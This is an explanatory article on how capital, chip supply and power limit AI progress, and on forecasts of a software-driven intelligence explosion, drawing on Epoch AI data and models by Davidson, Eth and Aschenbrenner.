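# Capital constraints before and during a software-driven intelligence explosion

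## What it means for capital to limit AI progress

A capital constraint is a limit on AI progress that comes from how much money a developer can raise or earn to pay for compute, the calculating capacity of the specialised chips that train and run its models. These chips are housed in data centres that can draw as much power as a small city. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Developers get this money from investors, lenders and customers, and a developer that can't get enough has to use fewer chips.

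People who study AI progress disagree about how much capital will limit it once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Some expect capital to matter much less, because these systems would find better algorithms for existing chips. Others reply that automated research also needs a lot of compute, which costs money.

### Money and installed hardware

Money becomes compute only when working chips are delivered, and larger orders take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave rough estimates of the wait in 2025. A developer spending less than $30 million can rent chips almost at once, while one spending up to $1 billion usually buys them and waits about half a year. Spending around $3 billion requires a new data centre, which takes one or two years, and spending $300 billion requires new chip factories, which take four or five. Builders are sometimes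 much faster. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Builders are now putting up the largest sites extraordinarily quickly, but these still take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Installed hardware means existing chips and data centres that a developer owns or has under contract. It is cheap for an owner to keep running. Epoch AI's model of a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment puts the total cost at $8.5 billion a year. The model's electricity price and usage rates imply that power accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that. Most of the rest is the price of the equipment, spread over its working life. An owner who had already paid for the chips could therefore keep using them for a small fraction of their price, even if new funding stopped.

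Developers that rent their compute are in a weaker position than those that own it. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains. Their contracts typically cover reserved chip capacity, networking and storage rather than buildings, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026).

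Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company created to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for Anthropic's use. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and its payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, the supplier that guarantees most of the debt, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Anthropic therefore doesn't need to raise more money from investors to keep the chips, but it does need enough cash to make every payment.

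A company can also rent chips that are already running for someone else. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and part of a second site. Because Colossus 1 already existed, renting it increased Anthropic's compute without adding to the world's total.

### Four uses for the same chips

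A developer can use a chip in four ways. Two are forms of inference, which means running a trained model. The model can answer customers' requests, or it can work as an AI researcher inside the company, writing code and planning experiments. The chip can also run experiments that test research ideas, often on small models, or contribute to a final training run, which produces a model for release.

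Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Research compute covers all the computing a developer does for research and development, including making synthetic training data and training models it never releases. Accounts of AI spending often count only the final run as research.

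An hour of chip time used for one purpose can't be used for the other three. Only the first purpose brings in money immediately, and a renter needs that money to pay for the lease.

### Effective compute and the software loop

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and its researchers find training methods that reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation. Without adding any chips, the developer can now train models that would have taken a million chips with the old methods. Its effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, has grown tenfold.

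A tenfold gain is plausible. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that training software improves about tenfold every year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Usable capacity can also outgrow raw compute in inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while compute had grown 2.6 times.

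In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates without additional hardware because AI systems do the research that improves AI algorithms. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then find still better algorithms.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish the software loop from two others, one where AI designs better chips and one where AI and robots build more of them. They expect the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual, and to run fastest. Training a new leading model takes about three months, while producing a large stock of a new chip takes many months and building factories takes years. Even a fast loop can slow down and stop. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to software research, meaning how many times software efficiency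 doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

That research input consists of cognitive labour, which is the thinking done by people or AI systems, and experiment compute. Experiments are needed because many ideas that look good on paper fail when tried. Automation could enormously increase cognitive labour without increasing experiment compute. Much of the dispute is about how far better thinking can make up for fewer or smaller experiments.

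### When a constraint binds

Economists say a constraint binds when loosening it slightly would change the result. Here the result is the speed of AI progress, so capital binds if a little more money would make progress faster.

Suppose a company has fifty promising research ideas but only enough chips to test ten of them a month, and a cloud provider has idle chips for rent. Capital is limiting the company's research, because with another million dollars it could rent enough chips to test an eleventh idea this month.

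Now suppose that every provider has sold out and the next data centre opens in eighteen months. The company raises the same million, and tests ten ideas this month and ten the next. It may need chips as badly as before, but capital does not bind, because for the time being money cannot get them. (Money would be equally useless to a company with idle chips and no ideas worth testing.)

The second case changes over a longer period. The company could use its million to reserve space in the new data centre, and so test more ideas two years from now. Capital can therefore limit progress over three years even if it doesn't over six months. Any claim about whether capital limits progress should specify a period, especially if the claim is about an explosion that might be over in months.

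### The disputed claim

The claim is that funding limits AI progress until AI can do AI research, because developers need money to buy chips for larger training runs and more experiments. After that point, new funding would matter little, because AI systems running on installed chips could improve the software faster than developers could buy and install more chips.

How much capital limits AI progress during a software-driven intelligence explosion depends largely on timing. If training a new model takes three months and building a data centre takes eighteen, a developer could train six generations of models, one after another, before a data centre ordered at the start was ready.

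Hardware still matters under this claim. Davidson and colleagues argue that whoever starts with the most AI chips and the best algorithms can run a faster explosion and reach advanced capabilities first. Earlier spending pays for those chips, so someone who accepts both halves of the claim has every reason to spend heavily before automation arrives. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that better algorithms will probably raise spending on chips. Heavy spending after automation arrives would not refute the second half of the claim, though, because companies might well place large orders during an explosion and receive the chips too late to affect it.

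The second half could fail in four ways. Most directly, AI systems that do research could cost too much to run. If each one needs many chips for inference, a developer may not be able to afford enough of these systems to add much to its human staff.

Experiments might also run short of compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the worry that, although researchers can get more from a fixed number of chips by designing better experiments, progress will slow once those experiments are as good as they can be. There is some historical evidence for this. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports a review of past algorithmic advances, which found that the largest ones took large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

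The chips may instead exist but be busy serving paying customers. A developer that moves them to research gives up revenue and still owes any lease payments. It would then need outside money just to keep the hardware it has.

Finally, progress might fade without new hardware, even with plenty of AI researchers and experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a training budget of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that budget. Some of what looks like software progress therefore comes from a few good designs gaining a larger advantage as developers use more chips, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips would lose that source of gains. However, these training runs were very small, and the paper extrapolates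 from them across about five orders of magnitude. Better training data may also bring gains without extra scale. Weighing all this, Epoch AI considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than it did before, though still possible.

None of these failures would automatically make capital binding again. If experiments lack compute and no one can supply more chips for eighteen months, progress slows, and extra money can't speed it up in the meantime. Other obstacles have little to do with chips. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, mention that new algorithms may become harder to find. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that progress could stall because it is difficult to divide research among millions of AI researchers and combine their results. Either problem could stall an explosion even at a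 company with more money than it can use.

### Shortages of money, chips and power

A developer that says it lacks compute may mean that it cannot pay for chips, that no one has chips to sell, or that there is no electricity to run them. Lenders and investors can solve the first problem, sometimes quickly, as the guarantee behind Anthropic's lease shows. Solving the second requires more factory capacity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

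Electricity depends on grid connections and permits. Lovely (2026) writes in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that the shell of an American data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, while its power supply takes four years on average. Spending more does not easily shorten the wait for power, even though Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt data centre more than $500 million over its life.

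Observers disagree about whether capital is the main constraint on building AI infrastructure. The Information has called capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck. It reports an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that one gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI, however, concludes from Anthropic's borrowing that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint on the leading developers' compute in the near term.

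Epoch AI notes that by May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. This suggests that chips were scarcer than money, since a shortage of money should leave chips idle and lower rents.

When chips are scarce, the highest bidder gets them, so a developer that is outbid is short of money even if the industry as a whole is not. With another billion dollars, that developer could rent chips that would otherwise have gone to a rival. If every developer had another billion, most of the money would go into higher rents until factories and power stations caught up with demand.

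## Spare hardware and rising budgets, 2010 to 2024

The idea that existing hardware could be enough for an intelligence explosion is older than today's language models. It emerged when training an AI system cost very little, and people who thought about the subject mostly asked how fast computers would get and whether anyone would learn to program a mind. They rarely asked who would pay for the computers. That became a serious question only with deep learning, when training costs began to rise every year.

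### Hardware waiting for software

Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, a small research group in California, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University spoke about the idea at a conference in Munich in October 2010. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), examined a forecast by several AI researchers. These researchers reasoned that because computers were improving exponentially, processing power beyond that of a human brain would be cheap within a few decades. Programmers would then probably need no more than two decades to write software with human-level abilities, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

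The step from hardware to software is the weak one, since people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, recalled that much of the talk dealt with this step. Faster machines had clearly helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but new software had often helped more. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that had to be done in sequence. If so, 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten.

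Shulman and Sandberg then asked how much computing power would be available when the first human-level AI appeared. If hardware had been the obstacle, the first AI would run on the largest machine its makers could afford. They would have little capacity left for extra copies, and an intelligence explosion could go only as fast as new hardware arrived. If software had been the obstacle, powerful enough hardware would have existed for years, and the makers could immediately run many copies of the AI, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang".

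Suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and that a laboratory with a fixed budget can first afford the hardware to run one human-level AI in 2030. If the software is ready that year, the laboratory starts with one copy and can't run a thousand until 2050. If the software isn't ready until 2050, the laboratory can run a thousand copies from the first day.

So people who are optimistic about software should expect human-level AI early, followed by a fairly gradual explosion, while pessimists should expect a late and very sudden explosion. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for an explosion that was both late and smooth. A few months later, Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, listed the overhang as one of four reasons to expect a fast transition.

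Shulman and Sandberg's two cases differ in how much money matters, though neither was writing about investors. With an overhang, a laboratory already has more computing power than it needs, so funding has little effect on what happens next. If there is no overhang, the laboratory has spent all it can, and another million dollars buys another copy of the AI. The 2010 argument therefore contains an early form of both sides of the later dispute.

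It also assumed that someone would write the software first and then look for machines to run it on. But training a capable deep learning model takes a great deal of hardware, so developers who wanted better software had to buy more hardware. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

### The price of a training run

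*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful early study of what developers paid. It covers 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

Their preferred method treats a chip as an asset that loses value as better chips appear. They added up the price of the chips, servers and networking, and charged each training run for the value the hardware lost during the run. The charge is about 32% of the hardware's value for a full year of use, and proportionally less for a shorter run. For example, using 10,000 chips worth $20,000 each for three months would cost about $16 million plus electricity, while buying them would cost $200 million.

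By this measure, the cost of training a leading model grew 2.4 times a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023, was the most expensive at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. As a check, Cottier and colleagues priced each run at cloud rental rates, which gave costs about twice as high on average but nearly the same growth rate, 2.5 times a year. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures, which could be wrong by a factor of three or four, or five for models trained on Google's own chips.

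The $40 million figure for GPT-4 covers only the part of the hardware's value that one training run used up. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire. The acquisition cost matters more for a capital constraint, because somebody has to put up the $800 million before the first run starts. Being able to reuse the chips afterwards doesn't help a developer that can't afford to buy them.

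For four models, GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole development effort, including experiments and salaries:

| Part of the cost | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% |
| Research staff, including shares in the company | 29–49% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

The staff share of development costs is surprisingly large. It changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though the hardware cost rose from $4 million to $90 million. The number of listed contributors also rose, from 25 to 284. Automating research would reduce spending on salaries but add to spending on hardware, because AI researchers need chips to run on.

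Cottier and colleagues estimated, from little evidence, that total development compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. Epoch AI's ratio of about ten for OpenAI in 2024 is much higher, though it also counts basic research.

If costs grow 2.4 times a year, the price of a frontier training run would rise from $40 million in March 2023 to $1 billion by the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues concluded that only a few large companies and governments would be able to pay for work at the frontier. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought costs were rising faster. He said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

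The evidence since then is mixed. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates to track the cost of the most expensive known training run. By July 2026 the record was about $400 million, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The 2.4-fold trend would have put it at about $740 million by then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, which would have taken the record from GPT-4's cost to more than $2 billion. The record covers only models whose cost Epoch AI could estimate, so it may well be missing the most expensive ones. The forecast looks roughly right, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it yet.

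Total spending has risen much faster than the record cost of a training run. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. By then, the cost of a final training run had become a poor guide to how much capital a developer needs.

### More chips, better chips and longer runs

A developer can increase the compute in a training run by using more chips, using faster chips or training for longer. Epoch AI found that, from 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by a factor of 1.53 and the speed of each chip by a factor of 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied rates add up, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

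A developer has to calculate what it will pay from performance per dollar rather than chip speed alone, because a chip that is 41% faster may also be 41% more expensive. Growth in training compute is then the product of growth in the value of the hardware, growth in performance per dollar and growth in the length of runs.

Take a developer with $1 billion of hardware that wants its training compute to grow fivefold a year, which is the average for leading language models since 2020. Performance per dollar has been rising 1.49 times a year and the length of runs about 1.4 times. Together these give a factor of 2.1, so the developer must increase the value of its hardware by 5 divided by 2.1, or 2.4 times a year. (The rates come from slightly different periods, so this is an illustration rather than a forecast.) The bill grows quickly if either source of help disappears:

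| What still improves | Yearly growth in hardware value | Hardware value after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar and length of runs | 2.4 times | $14 billion |
| Performance per dollar only | 3.4 times | $38 billion |
| Neither | 5 times | $125 billion |

Of the factors that have helped developers increase training compute, longer runs are the most likely to stop contributing. A very long run ties a developer to the chips and methods it started with, so a rival that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that leading models would reach this limit around 2027 if the trend continued. After that, developers would need more chips to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

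Better algorithms can reduce the bill much more than longer training runs do. If the developer wants effective compute to grow fivefold each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it needs to increase its spending by only 12% a year, even if its runs get no longer. This assumes that performance per dollar keeps rising as before. Leading developers have bought far more chips as well, rather than using better algorithms to save money.

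### Davidson's model of investment

In 2023 Tom Davidson combined spending, hardware and software in a single model. In his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, he asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). His best guess was that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20% system, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

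The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar, and dollars spent. All three depend partly on investment, because companies also pay for the research that improves software and chips. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had doubled computation per dollar about five times, while each doubling of cumulative spending on software research had doubled software efficiency only about 1.25 times.

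He expected investment to jump once AI had proved useful. Companies were then investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, and he believed that systems well short of AGI could add tens of trillions to the world economy. He assumed that investors would "wake up" to this when AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on, investment would make AI more useful, which would attract more investment. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the framework, describes a similar loop for hardware, in which better AI speeds up chip research, which makes compute cheaper.

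At first a developer can increase its spending very quickly by buying a larger share of the chips that the world makes anyway. In 2023 Davidson thought this share could still grow 1,000 to 10,000 times. In a sense this was a hardware overhang, though developers had to pay to use it. He assumed that after the wake-up the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips would triple every year until it reached a ceiling of about a tenth.

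Progress slows at the ceiling because spending on the largest run can then grow only as fast as the world's spending on chips, which Davidson expected to double about every three years. He also assumed that no run would ever cost more than about 1% of world output. He calculated that, without any help from AI, the effective compute of the largest run would grow about fivefold a year before the ceiling and 2.5-fold after it. If AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the 20% system, and the largest run's rising share of chips supplies a factor of ten, getting from the 20% system to AGI takes about eight years.

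Help from AI shortens the estimated time. If AI does half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and get through twice as much work. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, which Davidson guessed could add up to another factor of four. With this help included, his best guess fell to about five years. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions, and the median was about three years.

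Some simulated transitions took less than a year. Many of these began with a short distance to AGI and a largest run that used only a small share of the world's chips, so developers could cover most of the distance just by spending more. These transitions were fast because of higher spending, although people usually associate very fast transitions with software.

Davidson expected software to become the main driver of AI progress after AGI. AI systems would increase the labour available for software research more than tenfold, and software efficiency would first double in a month or less. He thought it more likely than not that software progress would then keep accelerating until AI's total cognitive output had grown by several orders of magnitude, though expensive experiments and months-long training runs might prevent this. In his model of software research, compute for experiments plays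 the role of machinery in a factory, and even unlimited AI researchers can't fully replace it.

Both halves of the claim that new funding stops mattering were therefore already present in 2023, though stated less precisely. Davidson's simulations couldn't test the claim directly because hardware kept growing throughout them. Models that hold hardware fixed came later. The investment figures are also the weakest part of his work. He described his assumptions about how spending would change as "hacky", and his model doesn't include companies that weigh costs against profits.

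Some of those figures were too low. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. This implies that spending on AI chips has been growing about 1.7-fold a year, doubling in about 16 months rather than three years. His idea of a ceiling has held up better. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute because they still use a minority of it. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend much more directly on chip production once their share is large.

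### A hundred million researchers

Davidson also considered how many AGIs a developer could run after training one. He guessed that training would take 10<sup>36</sup> operations with 2020 algorithms, and that running one AGI would take 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. To finish training in ten million seconds, or about four months, a developer would need chips capable of 10<sup>29</sup> operations a second. The same chips could then run ten trillion AGIs. This is the overhang Shulman and Sandberg described in 2010, but with a different cause. They had imagined computers improving for years while programmers still couldn't write the software, whereas Davidson's surplus exists because someone paid for enough chips to train the model.

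In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar calculation for 2027 in a footnote to "From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his essay on the future of AI. He expected companies to have the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips by then, each costing about a dollar an hour. At OpenAI's prices when he wrote, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, so the chips together could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which made the chips equal to nearly 200 million people working day and night. He set aside half of the chips for experiments, which left enough for about 100 million AI researchers, compared with the few hundred human researchers at a leading AI company at the time.

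The inputs are rough, as Aschenbrenner admitted, and the figure of 100 tokens a minute is little more than a guess. However, the conclusion holds even if the errors are very large. If each AI researcher needed ten times as many tokens, and each token took ten times as much computation, the chips could still run a million AI researchers.

How much these AI researchers would achieve is harder to establish. Aschenbrenner thought they could make algorithms about 100,000 times as efficient within a year, which would take human researchers a decade. He accepted that the number of researchers would grow much faster than the compute for their experiments, and called this probably the most important bottleneck. But he argued that AI researchers would use the compute at least ten times as well as people do, by checking code thoroughly before running it, predicting many results without an experiment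 and testing most ideas on small models. Colleagues at AI companies had told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments carefully could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten, though this was informed opinion rather than measurement.

His friend James Bradbury had raised a good objection. Universities employ tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers, who contribute little to the leading models, and Bradbury thought this was because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replied that many academics work on other problems and that few know the methods used inside the companies. He added that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more compute for experiments than OpenAI, yet didn't seem to be finding better algorithms much faster. Neither example settles the matter, since universities differ from companies in many ways besides compute, and the DeepMind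 comparison rests on a rumour.

Aschenbrenner's argument links the overhang to rising budgets, because the chips that would run his AI researchers exist only if companies have spent heavily for years. These chips are not really spare, though, since companies would have to take them from training or from paying customers. At his price of a dollar per chip per hour, 30 million chips cost about $260 billion a year, so running AI researchers on half of them would use about $130 billion of computing a year.

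## The 2025 argument that installed hardware is enough

Davidson's 2023 simulations couldn't show what software would achieve alone, because the supply of chips kept growing throughout them. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson ask whether progress would speed up or fade if AI systems took over all the research that improves AI software and the developer got no more hardware from then on.

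Eth and Davidson conclude that software progress could well speed up on installed hardware alone. If so, they argue, hardware constraints would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. This is the strongest form of the view that installed hardware is enough. They gave an explosion under these conditions a probability of 30% to 60%.

### More researchers on the same chips

Davidson pointed out in 2023 that the chips used to train a model can then run many copies of it. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

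These copies might be slow researchers at first. If a model needs thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as an expert does in one, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson didn't expect this to last, because they estimated that AI software was becoming twice as efficient about every six months. That figure is a compromise between two trends. The compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving every eight months, while the price of running one had been halving every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

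They guessed that with so many extra researchers, software might double in efficiency every month or two. After this first jump, the AI workforce keeps growing but the remaining improvements become harder to find, and what happens next depends on which effect is stronger.

### A toy model

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a model in which all progress consists of writing papers. At the start, the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

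Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes two months, and the next takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before but has twice as many researchers, it takes three quarters as long. The total time then approaches eight months as the number of doublings grows, so software would become infinitely efficient at the end of the eighth month.

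If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. The threshold between slowing and accelerating is a factor of two, at which the pace stays constant.

The infinity only marks the point where the model stops describing anything real. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recalls a similar curve that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted in 1960 to two thousand years of world population. That curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but the paper notes that the population was still finite a month before that date.

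### Returns to software research

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson describe the balance between the two effects with r, the returns to software research. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Gains in capability also count, so software has doubled if a smarter set of AI researchers produces as much as twice as many of the old ones would.

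To double software once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the one before. If research input is proportional to software efficiency, the AI workforce also does twice as much research per day as it did during the previous doubling. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the last. This factor is 0.89 when r is 1.2 and 1.19 when r is 0.8. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next ones go as follows:

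| Doubling of software efficiency | Time at r = 1.2 | Time at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 27 days | 36 days |
| Third | 24 days | 42 days |
| Fourth | 21 days | 50 days |
| Fifth | 19 days | 60 days |
| Tenth | 11 days | 143 days |
| First ten together | 188 days | 738 days |

Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take six months at r = 1.2 and two years at r = 0.8. At r = 1.2, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after nine months. Even at r = 0.8, software would become more than 100 times as efficient in the first year, compared with the 64-fold yearly gain that Eth and Davidson roughly estimated for software and hardware together in 2025.

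This model leaves out money, including the cost of chips, electricity, leases and running the AI researchers. Two developers with the same chips and software would progress at the same speed even if one had a billion dollars to spare and the other had nothing. The model shows that progress could accelerate without extra chips, but because Eth and Davidson assumed a fixed stock, it can't show that extra chips would be useless.

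### Evidence about r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson take most of their evidence from the work behind Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. The most relevant estimate of r, for image recognition, is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It uses the number of people publishing in the field as a proxy for research effort. Central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

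These figures leave out some gains, such as better ways of prompting a finished model. Eth and Davidson therefore raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had made all this progress while their compute was growing rapidly. The threshold of 1 is well within that range.

Newer estimates are somewhat more favourable to an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ho and Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Eth and Davidson both co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on their argument. The paper also concludes that automation had not yet raised productivity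 enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill themselves call the data and models behind earlier estimates flawed, partly because a count of researchers doesn't measure their quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes the model itself for treating quantity and quality as interchangeable. This implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates greater capability, which lets AI do more kinds of research task, from greater efficiency, which only lets the same chips do more of the tasks AI can already do.

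### Years of progress in one year

If r is above 1, progress accelerates, but it may not get very far. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how much progress would happen in a year. They consider AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies cognitive labour by 900, while the compute available for research stays the same.

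They then chose ranges for four inputs:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace of progress when cognitive labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input makes software progress accelerate much more slowly in Davidson and Houlden's model than in the toy model. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of software progress to thinking and half to experiments. Doubling cognitive labour therefore makes progress only about 1.23 times as fast. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software takes 0.97 times as long as the last, compared with 0.89 times in the toy model.

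The middle value of r starts from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. This is doubled because efficient training can also produce more capable models, then raised to 4 for improvements made after training. Compute for experiments no longer grows in the scenario, which reduces r to 3. Researchers also lose the chance to discover algorithms that work only on more hardware, which reduces it to 1.7. Finally, returns should worsen as software improves, which would leave r at 1.2 by 2030.

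Holding hardware fixed cuts the estimate of r from 4 to 1.7. This result is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. The doubling for more capable models is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using a factor of 1.7 instead of 2 lowers the final r to about 1.0, where progress neither accelerates nor fades.

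Davidson and Houlden drew values at random from the four ranges and ran the model for each draw. In about 60% of the runs, AI made more than three years' worth of progress within one year, and in about 20% it made more than ten. Three years is about the time between GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, and ChatGPT. They attribute half of recent AI progress to growing compute, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

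These percentages depend little on the feedback loop. Six years of software progress in one year requires an average speed-up of six, and twenty years requires twenty. Under the paper's assumptions, the initial speed-up has a 60% chance of being at least six and a 17% chance of being at least twenty. These chances are close to the published results, even though they include no acceleration. In the middle case, r also falls below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, so acceleration is slight and brief.

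The initial speed-up therefore deserves the most scrutiny, and the estimate of it is mostly informed opinion. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that this much extra labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. They gave higher figures when asked about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments. Other methods also suggested a speed-up of more than eight times, and Forethought chose a cautious middle value. All of these estimates depend on how much progress extra thinking can produce without extra compute for experiments.

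### The time it takes to train a successor

Many improvements help AI researchers only after someone has used them to train a new model, which takes about three months for a leading model. If every generation takes that long to train, finding ideas faster can't by itself keep progress accelerating for long.

Eth and Davidson reply that a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If its methods become 30 times as efficient, it can train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, all the runs together take less than 20 months, however many there are. At 75%, the total is less than eight months. Developers could also improve existing models without retraining them, although nobody knows how much the models would improve.

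Davidson explored the delay from retraining in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025). On his middle assumptions, software has to double about five times before its pace of improvement doubles. If the developer uses one more doubling to halve the training time, it needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes only 20% longer.

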